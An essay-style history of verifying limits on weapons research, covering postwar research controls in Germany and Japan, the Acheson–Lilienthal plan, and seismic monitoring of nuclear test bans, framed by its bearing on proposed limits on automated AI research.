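# Verifying limits on research: the record of arms control and its bearing on AI

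## What it means to check a limit on research

In arms control, states agree to restrain their weapons. Most arms control agreements apply to things that can be counted, such as missiles, warheads, ships and tonnes of material. A few restrict the work that produces weapons. These research limits govern what a state may investigate, develop or test, rather than what it may own or deploy. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, lists research first in its definition of arms control, ahead of development, production, fielding and use, but states have seldom started by limiting research. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed a series of treaties on bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, none of which restricted the underlying chemistry and engineering.

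States that accept a limit want to know whether the others keep it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on that question. This can be fairly straightforward for a missile silo, but it is hard for research because the early work on a weapon is small in scale, happens indoors and often looks just like civilian science.

By 2026 some researchers and company leaders wanted limits on AI research too. They feared that automated AI research, in which AI systems do much or all of the research and development, would raise capabilities faster than anyone could learn to control them. AI systems were already doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. A rule that applied only to finished products might take effect too late, since a dangerous system could do harm inside the laboratory that trained it.

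### From idea to weapon

A new ballistic missile begins as an idea and some calculations, which a foreign government will learn about only if it recruits an insider or intercepts the designers' communications. Engineers then test fuels, materials and guidance parts in a laboratory that looks like an ordinary building from outside. Purchases, published papers (or a sudden lack of them) and the movements of known specialists give hints, but mostly of a general interest in rockets.

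The work gets bigger once engineers build a prototype. They fire the engines on outdoor stands, which satellites can photograph. They then fly the whole missile in a field test. Satellites can register the heat of its exhaust, radars can follow its path, and listening posts can pick up its telemetry, the measurements it radios to the ground. Production needs factories and a supply of parts, and deployment needs bases and crews. By then, satellites can often count what has been deployed.

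An observable step is a stage of a research programme that outsiders can detect. For the missile, the best one is the flight test, but it comes late, after the state has spent years and a great deal of money and a constituency has formed that wants the weapon. In *Arms Control at the Stage of Research and Development* (1991), the physicist Annette Schaper described the resulting pattern, in which states had generally reached agreement only over weapons they had already deployed, weapons they had finished developing but not yet deployed, or futuristic weapons that nobody was likely to build soon. None of these categories covers an active research programme that somebody badly wants.

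Some weapons do not follow this path. A laboratory that grows a pathogen for study may already hold enough of it for an attack. In that case, research and production are not separate steps, and the work may never reach a large, visible stage.

Much early research is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so states that want to curb its military side risk losing civilian benefits too. Schaper thought it sometimes possible to tell what basic research is for, at least in big programmes, though people often conclude that it isn't. Her example was inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or particle beams crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fuses, a tiny version of what happens in a hydrogen bomb. Power engineers and bomb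 designers can both learn from it, but they need different machines. A power station has to get at least 100 times as much energy out of the pellet as the beams put in, and fire at least five times a second. For many military purposes, a ratio of 1 or less would be enough, at about one shot a day. A laser that has to cool for hours between shots is therefore far better suited to weapons physics than to power generation.

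That inference is not conclusive, because Schaper herself says the slow-cooling glass laser was also the only type likely to deliver enough energy in the near future. A genuine energy programme might therefore have bought one too. She also restricted her method to research that is large, expensive and centrally organised, because a government does not keep paying for such a programme without a stated purpose. The method is of little use for checking research by a handful of people with ordinary equipment.

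### How states watch each other

States do much of their monitoring from outside the other country, using their own satellites, radars, seismographs and listening posts. These are called national technical means, a phrase that first appeared in a treaty in 1972. According to *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, none of the American–Soviet treaties that relied on the term defined it, although they defined far more trivial things in detail. American officials did not want to list their sensitive systems, and they worried that an incomplete list would leave the rest unprotected. The Soviet Union, on the usual American account, did not want to recognise listening posts in third countries. The vagueness allowed for new instruments, but also for disputes about whether a particular antenna counted. Even photographic satellites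 were accepted only tacitly. Moscow at first called them a violation of international law, then dropped the objection in 1963 and never officially explained why.

The treaty duty of non-interference protects these instruments. A state that accepts it promises not to obstruct the other side's national technical means, for instance by jamming them, and not to deliberately conceal what the other side needs to see to verify compliance. States kept the right to hide military matters that the treaty did not cover, but the same satellites photographed both covered and uncovered matters, so the boundary between them was always sensitive.

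Other methods need more cooperation. A declaration is a state's formal report of its relevant sites, activities or tests. Even a false declaration gives monitors something to compare with the photographs, and an undeclared site is a discrepancy before anyone has proved what goes on there. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a violation could occur. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of American diplomats, described two limits of this method, which people tend to consider the best: the host state has to agree to every element of the visit, and inspectors see only one place at one time. The second limit is a real weakness for checking research, since a team can stop an experiment, tidy up and start again the next week.

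No method can guarantee that every violation will be detected, and the same Foreign Service Journal article says that no agreement is 100% verifiable. The alternative is to require detection early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, used this second standard. As worded in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, it requires that any militarily significant violation be detected "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator its benefit. Krass, in the conclusion of the same SIPRI book, thought it the only standard on which a verification system could work.

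People still disagree about which violations are "significant". Krass noticed that disputes about verification were often really disputes about doctrine, because someone who believes that a small edge matters between two huge arsenals will want to catch small violations. The word is even harder to apply to research. A hidden warhead has obvious military significance, whereas a hidden experiment has almost none until later experiments build on it. Catching the experiment early would leave years to respond, but there is least to observe at that stage.

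### The arithmetic of repetition

Repetition helps the watcher a great deal. Suppose that a programme needs n tests and that the watcher has a chance p of detecting each one. The chance of missing a single test is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a missile needs twenty field tests and a monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each. The chance of missing all twenty is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so the monitor has a 99.9% chance of detecting at least one. With twenty bench experiments and a 1% chance of detecting each, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so the monitor has only about an 18% chance of detecting any. It would take nearly 700 such experiments to bring that chance up to 99.9%.

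The watcher also tends to detect the field tests early, as Nitze's standard requires. The chance of having seen at least one is 66% after three tests and 83% after five.

A state can lower its chance of being detected by testing less. Schaper thought that laboratory fusion could significantly reduce the number of full-scale tests of a new nuclear weapon but not replace them, because a prototype involves far more design detail than the laboratory can imitate. If better laboratory work cut the twenty field tests to four, the chance of detecting at least one would fall from 99.9% to 76%.

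All these figures assume that the tests are independent, so that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing the next. In practice it often does. Suppose there are even odds that the state has a good hiding method, and that the watcher detects none of the tests if it does and 60% of them if it doesn't. The average chance of detection per test is still 30%, but the chance of noticing at least one of the twenty is now about 50%, because half the time the watcher misses every test. Using a site that no satellite covers would have this effect, and so would timing tests to avoid satellite passes. When someone combines small chances of detection into near-certainty, it is worth asking whether one method could hide every test.

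False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each lawful experiment has a 1% chance of looking like a violation, twenty lawful experiments will produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. For dual-use research, where most activity is innocent, this may be the more serious problem.

### What monitoring gives away

States rarely allow open access, even if it would make violations easier to detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) suggests that this is because monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying may also reveal where it is weak.

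The argument rests on a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. In each round the first state can fund a secret effort, which succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Opening up to monitoring raises τ. Whether the weapon is likely to arrive before detection depends on how λ compares with τ. With invented numbers, if λ is 5% a round, the weapon arrives first about 15% of the time when τ is 30% and about 84% of the time when τ is 1%.

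A deal then has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ, because detection must be likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile. This minimum rises with the temptation to cheat. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm the other side than keep the deal. No inspections are necessary if the watcher's own intelligence already provides the minimum. Otherwise, a deal is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

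Temptation alone never rules out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always strike a deal, however fast one of them could arm and however decisive the new weapon would be. Deals are ruled out by the other information that monitoring reveals.

Between the world wars, for example, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have needed, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. The powers did manage to limit the building of large warships, which spies could track without anyone's permission. Missile telemetry shows the same overlap. The SIPRI chapter notes that the measurements that reveal a missile's throw-weight (the useful mass it can put on its path to the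 target) also help an enemy estimate its accuracy.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the activity and its surroundings. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and needs large plants, of which there are few. Weaponisation is quick and small in scale, could happen on many military bases, and can pass for conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would have to look into many more places to police it, and those places hold other secrets. Most weapons research resembles weaponisation.

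Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that the politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. Their cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, an impressive share. But they chose the cases, and we can't tell from the presence of the trade-off in each one how often it prevented a deal.

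### Six questions to ask of a research limit

Six questions help to separate the research limits that outsiders can check from the ones they cannot.

1. Does the work need an observable step? A long-range missile has to fly before its builders can trust it. Some research can reach a usable result without ever leaving the building.

2. Must the researchers repeat that step? Twenty flights give the watcher twenty chances. A single test may be enough if it is as loud as a nuclear explosion, but a quiet step that happens once is easy to miss.

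3. Does the legal line lie where outsiders can observe it? The ban on blinding lasers, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, sets no limit on a laser's power. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so the line runs through the designer's intention. The ban has held so far, which suggests that a line nobody can observe may survive when few states want the weapon. It would be a poor thing to rely on when they do.

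4. Does the agreement forbid hiding the step? Without a duty of non-interference, a state may lawfully encrypt, jam or cover up whatever the other side was counting on seeing.

5. Can inspectors look without learning secrets? This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again, and the answer depends on what else is in the building as much as on the research itself.

6. Who settles disputes? In Coe and Vaynman's model a signal of cheating is always true and both sides see it. Real evidence needs interpreting, and the accused state will have an explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union took their complaints to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The conservative authors of Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* counted the expectation of satisfactory answers there among the false assumptions of arms control. They were arguing a case against Soviet compliance, but the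 worry is not confined to hawks. In a working paper for Deep Cuts, an arms control commission with German, Russian and American members, Edward Ifft called the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and gave North Korea, Iraq and Iran as his examples.

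## 1945–1949: Controls on science in occupied Germany and Japan, and the first plan for atomic energy

After the Second World War the Allies governed Germany and Japan, so they controlled research there more directly than a treaty could. They could forbid whole subjects, license laboratories and prosecute scientists who disobeyed. In early 1946 American officials also had to work out how to control atomic energy among states that were not under occupation, and they concluded that a ban backed by inspectors would fail.

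### Law No. 25

Germany was governed by the Allied Control Council, made up of the American, British, French and Soviet commanders, each of whom also ran his own zone. They signed Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), in Berlin on 29 April 1946. The law had separate rules for applied research (including pilot plants, better manufacturing processes and trials of new devices) and fundamental research (exploratory work in search of new knowledge). How strict the rules were depended on two lists of subjects, Schedules A and B.

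| Research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Anything wholly or primarily military; applied work on a Schedule A subject; fundamental work that needed militarily valuable installations | Banned |
| Applied work on a Schedule B subject | Written permission from the zone commander first |
| Fundamental work on a Schedule A subject; applied work on a subject in neither list | Written notice first, describing the work and its potential |
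| Other fundamental work | No advance notice |

The Control Council's Schedule A covered applied nuclear physics, aircraft, rockets, jet engines, ships, radar, electronic methods of coding messages, and a list of chemicals. Some of the chemical entries were precise enough to check by measurement, such as hydrogen peroxide of more than 50% concentration, a rocket fuel. Schedule B listed subjects that Germans could research only with a general's written consent, including synthetic rubber, radioactivity outside medicine, and ball bearings.

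If fundamental research was not primarily military, the law banned it only where it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. An inspector could judge that by looking at the equipment, without guessing the physicist's intentions. This clause covered only part of the problem, because the law also banned research "of a wholly or primarily military nature" and never defined the phrase.

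Only authorised establishments could do research. Every four months each one had to send the zone commander a technical report, which the Control Council wanted detailed enough for "competent persons to verify the correctness of the results". The establishment had to report who was in charge of each problem, the possible applications, where the money came from and how much was spent. It also had to register its research and technical staff and, when the commander asked, list its equipment and open its accounts. He could inspect as he saw fit. Senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis lost their posts, but past work on weapons alone was not a ground for dismissal. The Control Council set penalties of up to fifteen years' hard labour, and in serious cases death or hard labour for life.

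German laboratories did report their research. The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951), a catalogue of the reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948, runs to nearly 500 pages. Its Berlin entries include a laboratory with one listed researcher, who was working on fingernail preparations, and others that studied oil from cherry stones, rigor mortis in fish, and landscaping. Anyone looking for weapons research would have had to read through many entries like these. One physicist reported work on theoretical atomic physics and meteorology, which the law allowed as long as he kept to fundamental work without large installations. The catalogue is good evidence that laboratories reported, but it doesn't show how often anyone checked the reports, and the CIA labelled the contents "unevaluated".

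The Western Allies kept the power to control research when they allowed a West German government to form in 1949. The Occupation Statute, as printed in the Federal Register (1949), reserved disarmament to them, "including related fields of scientific research", along with the right to request and verify information. But when West Germany joined the Western alliance as a sovereign state in 1955, its pledge on atomic, biological and chemical weapons was not to manufacture them on its territory.

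### The cyclotrons

In Japan, where the United States ran the occupation almost alone, the first rule was narrower. *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy* (Tanaka, 2013) uses the occupation's files to reconstruct what happened. A directive of 22 September 1945 told all laboratories to report their research since 1940 and to accept inspection at any time. It forbade the large-scale separation of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and of other radioactive materials. Read literally, it allowed the rest of nuclear physics. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, had just recommended much the same after leading a scientific mission to Japan that found no sign of an attempt to build a bomb.

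The physicist Yoshio Nishina applied in October to run a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles in a magnetic field so they can break up atomic nuclei. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) lists his purposes as biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. He received his permit within two days. Two weeks later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the occupation to seize all atomic research facilities and to allow no research on atomic energy "and related matters". Headquarters in Tokyo was unsure whether the permit still held, so it asked Washington. The War Department answered on 10 November with an order to destroy the cyclotrons.

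Army engineers began taking apart Japan's four cyclotrons on 24 November, in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto at the same time. Low found that reports of a fifth arose because American personnel had mistaken other equipment in Osaka for a cyclotron. Bunsaku Arakatsu, who ran the Kyoto machine, protested that it had no military use. He slightly overstated the case, since the Americans had adapted cyclotron technology to separate uranium for their own bomb, but a research cyclotron was nowhere near capable of producing a bomb.

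American scientists were furious. In a statement quoted by Time, those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime bomb project had enriched its uranium, called the destruction a "wanton and stupid" crime against mankind. They compared it to the German burning of the library at Louvain and said that people who could not tell a research machine from a 16-inch gun should not be in authority. Compton wrote in similar terms to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, who admitted on 15 December that the order had been a mistake. Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who had asked an aide to "secure" the cyclotrons. Somebody apparently took this to mean destroying them.

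On the day of Patterson's apology, the Joint Chiefs sent occupation headquarters in Tokyo a new, secret order. It released the detained scientists and let them return to their laboratories, but it kept the ban on atomic research and required regular physical checks and the seizure of uranium and thorium. Tanaka points out that Japanese physicists had seen only the September directive, so they could not have known that the occupation now meant to forbid nuclear physics in general. Headquarters had to rely on the physicists' self-restraint but was not allowed to tell them about the new rule.

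Japanese scientists mostly complied. In Low's account, Nishina's was the only research programme that ended because the occupation objected to it. Other scientists avoided anything that might look like a violation. Their caution was compliance of a sort, but it probably also prevented a good deal of harmless research, which a count of violations would not show.

Headquarters also needed people who understood the research they were monitoring. It got two American physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who had worked on radar during the war. Neither had taken part in the bomb project, so, as Low notes, they could not pass its secrets to the Japanese. But this also left them monitoring Japan's nuclear physicists with no experience of building a bomb.

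By the summer of 1946 the United States wanted to relax the ban. In August it proposed to the Far Eastern Commission, the eleven Allied states that set policy for Japan, that basic nuclear physics and its teaching should resume under supervision. According to Tanaka, this was because the ban had become inconsistent with American policy elsewhere. Law No. 25 allowed such work in Germany, whose wartime atomic research had been far more advanced, and the American plan for international control would leave harmless research unrestricted. The Australian Embassy in Washington (1946) reported that Australia, New Zealand, India and France opposed the proposal, and that the American delegate could not say why his government had introduced it.

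The Americans tried again in December. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23* (1946) copied the German test almost word for word, so that non-military fundamental research would be illegal only if it needed militarily valuable installations. The Soviet delegate replied that the Allies had adopted the German law before the United Nations began negotiating over atomic energy. According to Tanaka, he suspected that the United States wanted to draw Japanese scientists into its own nuclear work. On 30 January 1947 the commission unanimously adopted a text that banned all atomic energy research in Japan "of either a fundamental or applied nature". The Australian Embassy in Washington had cabled a draft of the text home.

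The ban formally lasted until the peace treaty took effect in April 1952, but it had begun to weaken by then. In 1951 the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, persuaded a reluctant occupation headquarters to let the Japanese build a small one.

### What occupation supplied

An occupying army avoids most of the obstacles to checking research. Its inspectors need nobody's consent, and it can demand the name of every researcher and the source of every grant. It also settles disputes over evidence. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, the limit on how much a state can safely reveal to a rival, does not apply either, because a disarmed country under foreign rule cannot refuse inspection. No state would grant these powers to an equal. The closest later case is the inspection of Iraq after its defeat in 1991.

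Even so, the controls worked less well than such powers might suggest. The occupiers destroyed the wrong machines, kept one of the rules secret and disagreed about what to forbid. Neither Germany nor Japan built a bomb in these years, but both were ruined, poor and occupied by foreign troops, so the research rules were at most a small part of the reason.

### The case against inspectors

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position on the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. The best known was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They worked almost full time for more than seven weeks and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*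 (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which states would promise not to build bombs, run their own atomic industries and admit inspectors. They reasoned that most of the steps in producing atomic energy are dual-use. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner's purpose. Inspectors would therefore have to watch lawful plants for small diversions of material and judge what a government intended to do with plants it was allowed to have.

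Rivalry would make this worse, because each government would know that its neighbours' lawful plants brought them close to a bomb and would want to be at least as close itself. The consultants thought that no inspectorate, however skilled, could withstand the suspicion this would create.

They also doubted that the inspectors would be good enough. Looking for other people's misdeeds would not attract first-rate scientists, and an inspector who did no research would fall behind those he was inspecting and might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. Acheson (1946), in the covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, therefore preferred an agency with constructive work of its own to one with "merely police-like powers".

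### Dangerous and safe work

Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from states and give it to an international Atomic Development Authority. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so with small alterations: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. The Authority would control uranium mines, own and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States, universities and companies could do the rest, including medical and scientific work with radioactive isotopes and research with small reactors.

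This made violations much easier to recognise. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any unauthorised mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish whether its ore was meant for peaceful purposes. The plan could not stop a physicist from designing a bomb at his desk, but a design is not much use without plutonium or enriched uranium, and making those takes large plants.

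The consultants wanted the Authority to study how to make atomic bombs, even though its purpose was to prevent them. They expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move as knowledge advanced, and thought only an organisation at the front of the field would notice. They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its soil, other governments would be warned and would have plants within reach too.

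One part of the boundary came into question as soon as the report was public. The consultants hoped that states could safely run larger power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained other isotopes that made it hard to use in a bomb. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, described a conference of bomb-project scientists whom Groves had called to judge how much safety denaturing gave. They thought it useful, but did not think a whole system of control could rest on it.

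The United States would also have had to give up secrets. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that knowledge was part of the American monopoly and that even theoretical information could speed up a rival's bomb. Yet other states could hardly judge a plan for controlling a technology they did not understand. The report therefore proposed releasing the knowledge in stages, beginning with what the negotiators needed.

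### Baruch and Gromyko

The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on explosives research, but he added a demand for swift and certain punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

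Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June, in an address listed in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *1946 Archives*. He wanted the steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy all their weapons within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. He refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials also objected to the Authority because they expected the United States and its friends to dominate it, and because it would have owned and run a whole branch of Soviet industry.

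The order of the steps mattered because only the United States had bombs. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium, and seen other things there too, while the American arsenal was still in place. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch's demand on the veto made agreement less likely, but the original version of his plan might well have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

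On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed periodic international inspection of atomic plants that would stay under national control. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected that arrangement, and the Western majority turned it down. The commission reported in 1948 that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

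## 1957–1963: Detecting nuclear tests by seismograph, and the ban that left out underground tests

Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, neither side was likely to hand its atomic industry to an international authority. By the mid-1950s governments were discussing a smaller step, a ban on test explosions. A ban would limit research because designers could no longer explode a new warhead to see whether it worked. They could still do calculations and set off ordinary explosives in a laboratory, but in the 1950s that was often not enough. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that designers could not reliably calculate whether a warhead would stay harmless if its conventional explosive went off by accident. More than a third of the laboratory's 29 tests of one new type of design between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests.

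Most of the public pressure for a ban came from fear of fallout rather than concern about warhead design. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Many doctors and biologists feared that continued testing would cause genetic damage around the world. A treaty could deal with fallout without doing much to limit weapons research.

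### How a seismic network finds an explosion

An explosion in the air produces sound, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that other countries can collect. If a state buries the bomb deeply enough, the debris stays underground and only seismic waves reach distant instruments. Some of these, called body waves, travel through the Earth's deep interior. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression much like sound. The slower S-wave shakes the rock at right angles to its direction of travel. Other seismic waves, called surface waves, spread over the ground, and a typical one takes about twenty seconds to complete a cycle.

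In a 1988 report to Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment distinguished between detecting an event and identifying it. Detecting an event means recognising that it happened and working out where. Seismometers also pick up wind, ocean waves and traffic, so the signal has to stand out from this noise. Seismologists must then decide which signals at different stations came from the same event. P-waves reach near stations before far ones, so seismologists look for the place and time of origin that best fit the arrival times. Waves that bounce off the surface above the source arrive slightly later and help to show its depth.

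Identification means deciding whether the source was a nuclear explosion. Location and depth settle most cases. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. For the rest, seismologists rely on differences in how explosions and earthquakes move rock. An explosion pushes outward on the rock about equally in all directions, which makes strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, which produces much more sideways motion.

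In 1958 the only accepted test for telling an explosion from an earthquake was "first motion". When the P-wave arrives, an explosion should push the ground upward at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should pull it downward at some of them. But the P-wave often emerges so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

A better method compares surface waves with body waves. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute, reports that earthquakes in Nevada had surface waves averaging 0.8 magnitude units larger than those of explosions with equally strong body waves. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times (10^0.8) as large. Seismologists developed the method in the early 1960s, too late to affect the negotiations.

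### The Conference of Experts

The United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Its yield, the energy it released, was equal to 1.7 kilotons of TNT. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that seismographs had not detected it beyond 250 miles (about 400 km). After other scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a recording in Alaska. The Alaskan detection was doubtful, because Richards and Zavales found many other signals of similar size in the same day's trace. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

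Rainier was the only underground nuclear test on record when scientists from East and West met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study how to monitor a ban. The American government thought the conference would establish whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviet government regarded it as a formality before a treaty.

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Western scientists wanted a clear first motion at five stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, supplemented by existing earthquake stations. The Western side objected that a host government could disguise an explosion as an earthquake by switching a few wires at most of the existing stations, so that they would record an upward motion as a downward one.

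The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA soon afterwards, reports that the Soviet Union would have accepted 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with 30 or more staff. The network was supposed to identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. It would also detect one-kiloton underground explosions, but could distinguish only a few of them from earthquakes.

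An estimated 20 to 100 seismic events a year at five kilotons and above would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit them. Scoville did not expect this to be easy, because the debris from a deep test would be confined to a small volume of rock. A team would look for recent tunnels, excavations or instruments, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet to prove a violation. The experts did not settle whether an unidentified event would automatically lead to an inspection, as the West wanted, or whether each state could veto an inspection, as the Soviet Union wanted.

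Scoville thought the conference was evidence against what some American delegates had suspected when they arrived, that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a network that worked down to one kiloton, while the West had suggested five. The Soviet scientists had also resisted foreign observers, overflights and free access, which suggests that they were worried about espionage. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating.

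### Hardtack II and the big hole

Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. Earlier that month the United States had conducted Hardtack II, another series of tests in Nevada, which included two underground shots large enough to check the experts' conclusions. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as American scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first motion was harder to see. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a group of seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

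James Fisk, who had led the American delegation to the conference, told the same meeting that the new data had not much changed the prospects for detecting explosions. The problem was identifying them. If a five-kiloton explosion makes weaker waves than expected, it has to be distinguished from smaller earthquakes, which are much more common.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress a much more pessimistic estimate. He expected 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year that could pass for five-kiloton explosions, rather than 20 to 100, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales say that by the early 1970s the true number for those two countries had turned out to be about zero. Romney had made three errors, all of which made a ban look harder to check. He assumed that there were 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while the modern figure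 is about 7,500. The network could also detect smaller events than he thought, and an explosion of a given yield produced a larger magnitude than he thought.

The Soviet delegation first dismissed the Hardtack data because the seismographs were not the model the experts had specified. It later had a better argument, because the Americans had included readings from stations in the "shadow zone" in their average, which lowered the magnitudes they assigned to the tests. In this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from an explosion, a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves.

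Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a state might hide a test. If it exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and much less energy would go into seismic waves. He calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An official American panel thought a roughly tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to cheat. They eventually admitted the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

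Trials with ordinary explosives gave the theory some support. British scientists set off small TNT charges in cavities in the summer of 1959, and American scientists ran a similar series in March 1960, which pointed to a factor lower than 300. Nuclear evidence came only after the treaty. In 1964 the United States fired a device called Salmon in a Mississippi salt dome, and in 1966 it fired a much smaller one, Sterling, in the resulting cavity. The cavity muffled the second explosion substantially, though by less than Latter's maximum. But a state hiding its tests would have risked detection by making a cavity this way, because Salmon was itself an unmuffled nuclear explosion. Digging a cavity was slow and expensive. In 1962 American officials planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that they spent more than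 that without starting construction.

Cavity muffling might still hide small explosions. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) recalls a 2002 judgement that Russia and China could learn something from low-yield tests hidden this way, but that the results would add little to the threat they already posed. States with less testing experience were much less likely to be able to hide a significant test.

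### Research during the moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated, but they continued weapons research throughout the pause. Although the American commitment formally ended after 1959, none of the three tested again until September 1961.

In 1959, designers at Los Alamos discovered that several warheads already in service might not be safe in an accident. Redesigning them seemed to require nuclear tests. The laboratory instead proposed hydronuclear experiments, which use conventional explosives and nuclear material but release little or no nuclear energy. President Eisenhower approved them, and officials ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them underground. The largest nuclear energy release was less than the energy from half a pound of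 high explosive, far too little for a seismic network to detect. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the programme went virtually unnoticed outside the laboratory for more than a decade.

Nobody had discussed experiments this small when the moratorium began, and no official definition of a nuclear explosion existed to settle whether they counted. The experiments exposed some safety problems and helped to fix others, but Thorn and Westervelt say the experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new warheads of the most advanced type. They were arguing that a country with nuclear weapons can get into trouble if it stops testing, so they had reason to stress the limits of small experiments. Still, their account suggests that the moratorium deprived designers of something important, though it left them plenty of other work.

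The Soviet Union used the moratorium to prepare for further tests. At the end of August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, and within 60 days it had carried out 30 atmospheric tests, including one of more than 50 megatons. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made sizeable gains in warhead design and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. That research did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions. Scoville had been right that Moscow would leave openly, but the decision still surprised American officials. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to test.

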